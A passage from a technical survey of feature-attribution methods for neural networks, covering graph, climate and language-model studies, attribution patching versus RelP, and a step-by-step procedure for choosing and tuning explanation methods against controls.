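They tried 195 configurations for each combination of network, method and task, and kept the most accurate tenth, all above 95% accuracy. Integrated gradients and class activation mapping (CAM) performed best across most tasks and networks, and their lead was statistically significant in 90% of pairwise comparisons. CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, multiplies the last layer's values by the weights of the output layer. Maps were most accurate on the GCN, the simplest network. On Graph Nets the results varied widely and the best method depended on the task, perhaps because the shared values hold information that is no longer tied to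 any particular atom.

Another experiment introduced a misleading correlation into the training data. The labels depended on one substructure, but a second accompanied it more and more often, until the networks effectively learned to detect the pair. A faithful map should then mark both. CAM and integrated gradients followed this change most reliably on the GCN and the MPNN, while on Graph Nets the best method again depended on the task.

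Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues added blank molecules with random labels to the training data so that the networks would treat the baseline for integrated gradients as uninformative. This gave the method an advantage that it does not have when users apply it to an existing network. CAM only works on networks whose last step pools the values of all the atoms.

Attention weights did poorly as explanations in this study, partly because the researchers averaged them over layers. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) instead adds up the weights along the routes by which information reaches a node, which gave clearly better maps for the same kind of network.

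Later work also questioned the tests. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, argue that graph evaluations often rely on a few artificial datasets that are too simple to support broad conclusions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, describe a problem with removal tests on real graphs. These tests usually give the network only the part of a graph that the explanation marks as important. Such fragments differ from the complete graphs the network was trained on, and as with images, the prediction may change for that reason alone.

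### Climate maps

Climate researchers want to know which regions a network relied on, but they usually have no correct answer to compare an explanation with. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network to identify the decade of a global temperature map from a climate simulation. The two networks had similar accuracy. Bommer and colleagues converted each test result into a skill score, where 0 means no better than a random map and 1 is perfect.

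| Property tested | Did the pattern hold on both networks? |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness (ROAD) | Yes: Input times Gradient, integrated gradients and basic LRP beat the plain gradient and SmoothGrad |
| Response to random weights | Yes: the plain gradient and its smoothed versions did better |
| Stability under small changes | No: methods scored alike on the fully connected network but differed widely on the convolutional one |
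| Concentration of the map | Partly: LRP restricted to positive contributions did worse on the convolutional network |
| Localisation in the North Atlantic | No: the best method changed |

The sharpest reversal is in the last row, where LRP with only positive contributions located the North Atlantic best on the fully connected network and second worst on the convolutional one. No localisation score exceeded 0.33 on either network. Bommer and colleagues chose the North Atlantic because it cools in a recognised pattern as the climate warms, but the networks may not have relied on that region much, so the reversal is weak evidence about faithfulness.

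The faithfulness result is firmer, though it covers only two networks and 50 maps for each score. It also depends on what an input of zero represents. The researchers subtracted the average temperature at each location, so Input times Gradient assigns zero relevance to any location at its average temperature, even if the network uses the fact that the temperature is average. Their integrated gradients used an all-zero map as the baseline, the kind of average state that *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* later warned against.

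### Language models and their families

A language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an attribution map of its prompt explains a single predicted token. Attributing the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens is often more informative than attributing a single logit, because it shows why the model scored one token higher than the other.

Model families differ in ways that affect such maps. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2. All four have normalisation layers and smooth activation functions, but only Qwen2 and Gemma 2 also have gates that multiply two signals together. LRP needs an extra rule for these gates, as it does for Mamba's, so a map computed with GPT-2's rules would divide the credit differently. This is a reason to check input maps separately for each family, although *RelP* measured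 components inside the model rather than words in the prompt.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching tests whether an internal component affects a model's output. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, then rerun it on the first prompt with one component's values replaced by those from the second, and record the change in output. This measures the effect directly but requires a separate run for every component.

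Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a component with values $n$ and an output measure $\mathcal{L}$, the estimate is

$$\hat c(n) = \big(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\big)^{T}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n_{\text{original}}}$$

This applies Input times Gradient inside the model, using the other prompt as the reference, so it also overestimates an effect when a ReLU switches off partway between the two values.

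RelP (relevance patching) keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. In the experiments, the coefficient followed the LRP rules already described for normalisation layers, activation functions and gates, while the backward pass through attention stayed the same.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. In each prompt, two people go somewhere, one gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. The giver and recipient swap roles between the two prompts in a pair. The table gives each estimate's Pearson correlation with activation patching for three kinds of component: attention outputs, the outputs of the ordinary neuron layers (MLPs), and the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

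| Model | Attribution patching: attention | Attribution patching: MLP | Attribution patching: residual stream | RelP: attention | RelP: MLP | RelP: residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
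| Pythia-410M | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

For attention outputs, the gradient estimate was good on six of the eight models but poor on GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B. For MLP outputs, it ranged from useless on GPT-2 Large to good on Gemma 2. RelP was closer to activation patching than the gradient estimate was in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and slightly worse for attention in GPT-2 Small.

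Neither model size nor gating alone explains the pattern. The MLP correlation rose from GPT-2 Small to Medium and then fell sharply on Large, and attribution patching had its two best MLP results on models with gates. One badly estimated layer can produce a very low Pearson correlation, because a few extreme values can dominate it. In GPT-2 Small, a linear estimate is unreliable for the first MLP layer, which works almost like a second embedding of the word.

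In a separate experiment on Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP and integrated gradients to find the internal features that make a verb agree with its subject. The two sets of features reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, but integrated gradients needed ten steps. The drawback of RelP is that someone has to choose suitable rules for each model.

RelP's correlations were lowest, between 0.55 and 0.62, on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison. One model can't establish a trend, but the high correlations on GPT-2 may not carry over to much larger models. The comparison also covers only one simple task with matched prompts and a one-token answer. A practical check for a new model is to run activation patching on a sample of each kind of component and compare the results with RelP's estimates.

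## Choosing and tuning a method for a given model

Published rankings can narrow the list of candidates for a new model, but they cannot settle the choice, because the order of the methods changes with the network, the data and the test. The final comparison has to use the model itself. A practical procedure has eight steps:

1. Decide whether the question concerns sensitivity or contribution, and which output it concerns.
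2. Check that each method suits the model's layers and that the software really applies it.
3. For integrated gradients, check that the scores add up to the change in output.
4. Replace the learned weights with random ones and check that the map changes.
5. Score the candidates on the model's own data with at least two kinds of test, alongside a random map.
6. Tune the settings on one set of inputs and measure the final scores on another.
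7. Report where the remaining methods disagree.
8. If no method beats the random map, use no map.

Each step guards against a failure that researchers have documented, although nobody has tested the sequence as a whole.

### Why the question comes first

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all approximate the network $f$ near an input $x_0$ with a linear function $g$. Each method considers a set of changes $\xi$ to the input and makes the average error $\ell$ over those changes as small as possible:

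$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

The methods differ in how they measure the error and in which changes they consider:

| Method | Changes to the input |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Adding vanishingly small noise |
| SmoothGrad | Adding noise of a chosen size |
| Input times Gradient | Scaling the whole input by a factor just below 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Scaling the whole input by factors from 0 to 1 |
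| Occlusion | Setting one feature to zero |
| LIME | Setting random groups of features to zero |

In the earlier example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(3a-3)+2b$ at $a=b=2$, the gradient correctly predicts that lowering $a$ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.3. But extrapolating the gradient to $a=0$ predicts a fall of 6, twice the actual fall of 3. The integrated-gradients score of 3 matches the effect of setting $a$ to zero, but spreading that score evenly over the distance of 2 gives a fall of only 0.15 for the small change.

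Han and colleagues prove that this conflict is general, a result they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the largest error that the best linear function makes over the full range of inputs. However well an explanation fits one set of changes, its largest error on some other set is at least $d$. They prove this by finding an input where the explanation fits badly and building a set of changes around it. The bound is trivial for a linear model, where $d$ is zero, and the set of changes on which an explanation fails may be one that no user cares about. The theorem also does not cover guided backpropagation, deconvolution, Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT, which do not approximate the network in this way.

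The experiments are more directly useful. Han and colleagues applied several explanation methods to networks trained on life-expectancy and credit data, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. When they set those features to zero, integrated gradients, Input times Gradient, occlusion and LIME did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The choice of alteration therefore largely determines which method does best, so it should match the question being asked.

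For continuous data, they recommend the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, or a version of integrated gradients without the multiplication by the input, reasoning that an explanation of a linear model should return the model's weights. This is a good standard for measuring sensitivity but the wrong one for measuring contribution, because a feature's contribution to a linear model's output is its weight times its value.

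### What a contribution score cannot tell

Users often read a contribution score as a prediction of what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of clinical trials that took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Two models with one feature show how such a reading can fail:

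| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output for $x$ from 0 to 1 | $x$ | $3x$ |
| Output for $x$ above 1 | $x$ | $4-x$ |
| Output at $x=2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slope at $x=2$ | 1 | -1 |

Both scores are 2, but raising $x$ increases model A's output and lowers model B's. The scores don't reflect this difference because completeness ties each one to the total change in output from the baseline, regardless of how the output changes near the input.

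The theorem covers every method that has completeness and a second property, linearity: if a model merely adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. Suppose that a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the score alone. Specificity is the chance of recognising the first kind and sensitivity the chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. For any decision rule,

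$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule beats guessing.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which is usually true of a black image. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

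This is a worst-case result, and one trained network may be much simpler than the worst member of its class. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. Changing a single pixel hardly affects an image classifier, which may partly explain the image result.

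None of this changes what integrated gradients does by construction, which is to divide the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline among the input features. For questions about specific changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the changes and running the model. Their check used 20 altered copies of the input per feature. That takes 400 runs for a tabular input with 20 features but about three million for a 224 by 224 colour image, so with images the user has to alter patches instead of individual features.

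*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that, without assumptions about the model, common explanations add nothing to what a user can deduce from the prediction. They become informative if the user knows that the model is simple or robust.

Some users want to find a particular fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on birds that always appeared against sky and dogs that always appeared against bamboo. The network could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time when the images contained no animals, and maps from all 15 methods they tried highlighted the background. The maps were far less useful for finding wrong labels. When a tenth of the training labels were wrong, the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map for the same image from a network trained on the correct label.

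Even a correct map may not change a decision. In the same study, 54 people used the predictions and maps of dog classifiers to judge whether each model was ready for sale. They rejected most faulty models because the predictions were wrong. For the model with the background fault, many noticed that the maps highlighted unexpected areas, but some still recommended it.

The question an explanation answers also depends on which output is being explained. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that a feature can raise a class's logit and lower its probability. For example, a feature that adds 1 to the logit for "wolf" and 3 to the logit for "husky" raises the "wolf" logit but lowers the "wolf" probability, so a positive sign is correct for the logit and a negative sign is correct for the probability.

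### Checks before scoring

The next three steps take little effort and can rule out methods early. Checking the model's layers rules out guided backpropagation if the model has no ReLUs, and LRP if it has layers for which LRP has no rule. If the integrated gradients attributions don't add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input, the user needs more integration steps or a different baseline.

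The randomisation test should include the top layers, because randomising them has little effect on the maps of methods that pass back mainly positive signals. Adebayo and colleagues describe a realistic case in which a programming error resets the weights in a trained network's higher layers and such methods cannot reveal it. Another useful check is to explain a second class for the same input and see whether the map changes.

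### Scoring against a control

A score means little without a control, since maps that ignore the model can score well on some tests. The dummy maps that Stassin and colleagues used are a good set of controls. Random noise shows what a map with no information scores, an edge filter shows how much of the score comes from tracing outlines, and a blob in the centre shows how much comes from the usual position of objects.

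The tests should also be of different kinds, because two deletion tests with different fill colours share most of their faults. A planted shortcut or a retraining test has different faults. Full retraining takes a lot of computation, and Cai and colleagues argue that the original version, ROAR, is also biased. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with large negative scores remain. These pixels often lie on the object, so the retrained network can still recognise it. In one experiment with integrated gradients, removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores first brought accuracy 6% below that of random removal.

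Their alternative keeps the highest-ranked pixels and fine-tunes only the model's final layer on the resulting images. Higher accuracy indicates a better map. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this takes about a hundredth of the computation of full retraining. The earlier layers don't change, so the tested model stays closer to the original than it does in ROAR. Fine-tuning still changes the classifier, however, and redundant evidence can still hide differences between maps.

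### Settings can matter as much as the method

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied the settings of several methods on GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and adversarially trained versions of both, using 1,735 photographs that all four networks classified correctly. Occlusion was especially sensitive to patch size, and no single size suited both of two tennis ball images. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because the rest of the ball remained visible. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger patches marked an area bigger than the ball.

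Even changing the patch size from 53 pixels to 52 or 54, which left the maps looking almost the same, changed the localisation error of a typical image by about 10% on the two ordinary networks. Averages over a dataset hid much of this, because a new setting can improve some maps and worsen others. Judging a setting therefore requires looking at how much scores vary for individual images as well as at the average.

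The right setting also depends on the network. Across the tests, changing the settings affected scores 2.4 times as much on ordinary networks as on adversarially trained ones. The number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad made a clear difference on the ordinary networks but almost none on the adversarially trained ones.

Tuning a method to produce clean-looking maps can hide real differences between models. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of noisy input copies, the SmoothGrad map for the ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient of the adversarially trained version, which is a different classifier. Guided backpropagation had a similar effect, raising the average similarity from 0.239 to 0.377.

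LRP has far more settings than SmoothGrad, and its results also depend on how the software represents batch normalisation. In a trained network, this layer multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another, so software can fold it into the neighbouring convolution without changing the network's output. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, measured how this folding affects LRP. In the table, the first set of rules doubles positive contributions and subtracts negative ones, and the second uses the $z^+$ rule in the convolutional layers. The scores measure how far the output falls when the highest-ranked regions are blurred, so higher is better.

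| Network | First rules, original | First rules, folded | Second rules, original | Second rules, folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Folding helped both sets of rules on DenseNet-121, made no difference on ResNet-18, and badly hurt the first set on EfficientNet-B0, where it also reversed which set looked better. Folding does not affect methods based on the true gradient.

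Pahde and colleagues then searched for the best values of gamma, the setting that gives extra weight to positive contributions. They divided a VGG-13 into four groups of layers and tried six values in each group, with and without folding, for a total of 2,592 combinations. High values in the lowest layers helped in every test shown, but otherwise the best values differed for faithfulness, localisation and concentration. The user therefore has to choose which property to optimise before searching.

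A search also favors settings that scored well by chance. Suppose that 20 settings are equally good and the average score of each has a standard error of 0.007. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will look about 0.013 better than it is. To remove this bias, the final scores need to come from inputs that weren't used in the search. Han and colleagues make the same point about LIME, whose software usually doesn't set aside any altered copies of the input to check the fit.

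### A worked case: tissue slides

Suppose a laboratory has a ResNet-50 that classifies tissue images and wants to know which areas of an image supplied the evidence for a classification. Kowsar and colleagues published scores for such a network on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. The laboratory can rule out the plain gradient and SmoothGrad because its question is about contribution, and guided backpropagation because its maps barely depend on the class, which leaves seven methods.

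The benchmark has no random map. The closest substitute is Random Direction IG, which integrates gradients along randomly chosen directions. Kowsar and colleagues included it as a lower bound.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Information curve (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.378 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 0.346 | 0.479 |
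| IG-IDGI | 0.366 | 0.358 | 0.458 |
| Random Direction IG (control) | 0.362 | 0.355 | 0.511 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.356 | 0.329 | 0.487 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.351 | 0.380 | 0.458 |
| Blur IG | 0.345 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.326 | 0.306 | 0.500 |

Only occlusion and integrated gradients beat the control on both insertion and deletion, and no method beats it on the information curve. Occlusion (0.259) and integrated gradients (0.282) also do worse than the control (0.239) on infidelity, where lower is better. The control places third of 11 in the benchmark's overall ranking on this dataset, ahead of eight real methods.

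The problem may be the information curve. Occlusion and Grad-CAM both score exactly 0.500 on it for every image, as every method did on the datasets where the network assigned nearly every image to one class. But the lead in the other two tests is also small, with insertion minus deletion at 0.045 for occlusion, 0.028 for integrated gradients and 0.007 for the control. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM reached 0.465 with the same architecture.

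With thousands of images, the standard error of each average is about 0.001, so occlusion's lead is probably real, but it is too small to support conclusions about a single slide. The control is also imperfect because it uses the network's gradients and may carry some information. Based on these figures, the laboratory should not use any of the maps yet. It could repair the information curve, add a truly random map, and try larger occlusion patches on half of the images, then test the best size on the other half.

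### Selection guides and automatic tools

The selection guide that Kowsar and colleagues drew from their benchmark would have led the laboratory to a different method, because it recommends the plain gradient or SmoothGrad for a ResNet-50 and microscope images. On PathMNIST, SmoothGrad did worse than the control in every test except deletion. The guide relies on a summary table that gives SmoothGrad an average rank of 4.17 for microscopy, but the detailed results give it 6.67 on each of the three microscopy datasets.

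The advice for ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs is no clearer. The guide recommends SmoothGrad for faithfulness, but Grad-CAM ranks first in the summary table and guided backpropagation ranks first in the detailed results. Kowsar and colleagues tell users to verify any recommendation on their own model and data, so the guide is best treated as a list of candidates.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a tool, *PnPXAI*, that automates part of the procedure. It traces a model's layers, looks up the methods that suit them and searches for good settings, by default those that maximise a single measure of faithfulness. They tried it on a ResNet-50 trained to detect liver tumours in scans. The tool proposed 14 methods, and tuning moved most of their maps closer to the liver, with the largest gains for LIME and the related KernelSHAP. Kim and colleagues counted healthy liver as a correct location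 too, so the result does not show that the maps found the tumours.

The lookup table sorts methods by whether they run, which doesn't ensure that their explanations are faithful. It lists Grad-CAM only for convolutional networks, although Grad-CAM did well on standard vision transformers in two benchmarks. It lists Input times Gradient for transformers without warning that layer normalisation makes the scores cancel. The tool tunes on the data the user supplies, so the user has to set aside other inputs for the final check.

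In a survey of 31 developers and researchers, the tool's main features scored about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, which is a measure of convenience. Of the 27 participants who had used explanation methods before, 70% said explanations were hard to trust, and producing maps faster does not solve that problem.

### Objections to choosing by test scores

Tuning a method to score well on a test may exploit the test's faults. Cai and colleagues cite work showing that a search can find deletion orders that maximise the change in output without reflecting how the model works. In Pahde and colleagues' results for the original VGG-16, Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to the $z^+$ rule, had the best localisation score, meaning that it was best at placing its highest values on the object. Tuning for localisation alone would have selected this method, even though it gave practically the same map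 whichever class it explained.

Using separate data does not help here, because the fault is the same on every image. It is better to first remove methods that fail the checks on weights and classes. One kind of test can then be used to choose among the rest and another to confirm the choice, although this does not protect against faults that all the tests share.

Pahde and colleagues found that LRP maps for different classes became more alike on DenseNet-121 after folding, which they attribute to a sharper focus on the object. Some similarity is therefore acceptable in the class check when an image contains a single object, but near-identity is not.

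Being free to choose a method also lets people pick maps that make their model look good. Elangovan and Ting note that a developer could report InceptionV3's high stability with LayerCAM and leave out the lower figure for Grad-CAM++. They cite a review in which one in three studies of explanation methods relied only on selected examples. To prevent this, developers can write down the candidate methods, tests and pass marks before computing any scores, publish the scores of the rejected methods, and use the same method for every input.

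Elangovan and Ting go further and argue that no accepted way of matching methods to architectures exists. In their view, Grad-CAM is common in medical imaging by convention and not because anyone has validated it for the networks in use. They make four demands:

- Papers that make general claims about explanations should test at least two methods with different mathematical foundations.
- Companies that seek approval for a medical device should name its explanation method, and a change of method should require new validation.
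- Developers should choose, among equally accurate networks, one whose maps are stable with several methods.
- Benchmarks should penalise networks whose stability depends on the method.

They are right that there is no accepted rule for matching a method to a model, which is a reason to test methods on each model. Their second demand takes little work to meet and is well supported. It should extend to the settings, the software version and the model output being explained, since changing any of these can alter a map as much as changing the method.

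The case for the last two demands is weaker because it rests on their chest X-ray experiment, which covered three networks and two closely related methods and did not measure faithfulness. Requiring two methods is sensible, but the second adds evidence only if it has passed the same tests. Agreement alone is not enough. Input times Gradient and integrated gradients agree perfectly on a ReLU network without biases, and guided backpropagation and deconvolution can agree because both reproduce the image.

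Elangovan and Ting accept that methods measure different things, so a sensitivity map and a contribution map may differ without either being wrong. If two methods that measure the same thing both pass, the user should report how far their rankings agree and avoid firm claims about features they rank differently.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If retraining produces an equally good model that relies on a different member of a correlated pair, a faithful ranking has to change too. A user who wants to explain one deployed model should accept that change, but a scientist studying the data should treat strongly correlated features as tied or score them as a group.

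The method with the best average record is a reasonable first candidate, but it still has to beat a control on the model in question. Some favor using one such method for every model, which saves work and removes the temptation to pick among methods. However, recommendations differ. Nourelahi and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, while Input times Gradient tops the Meta-Rank leaderboard. A method that does well on average can also fail completely on a particular model. On EfficientViT-B2, for example, Grad-CAM did worse than random points in the Pointing Game.

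The last alternative is to replace the model with one built for explanation, such as a B-cos network. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes a network that bases its predictions on groups of features and reports a score for each group. The paper proves that scores for single features cannot represent even some very simple functions if the features are correlated, while scores for groups can. This is a strong argument for a group-based network if a team is still choosing its model and can accept a possible loss of accuracy. For an existing model, scoring patches or phrases instead of single pixels or words may reduce the problem with single-feature scores.
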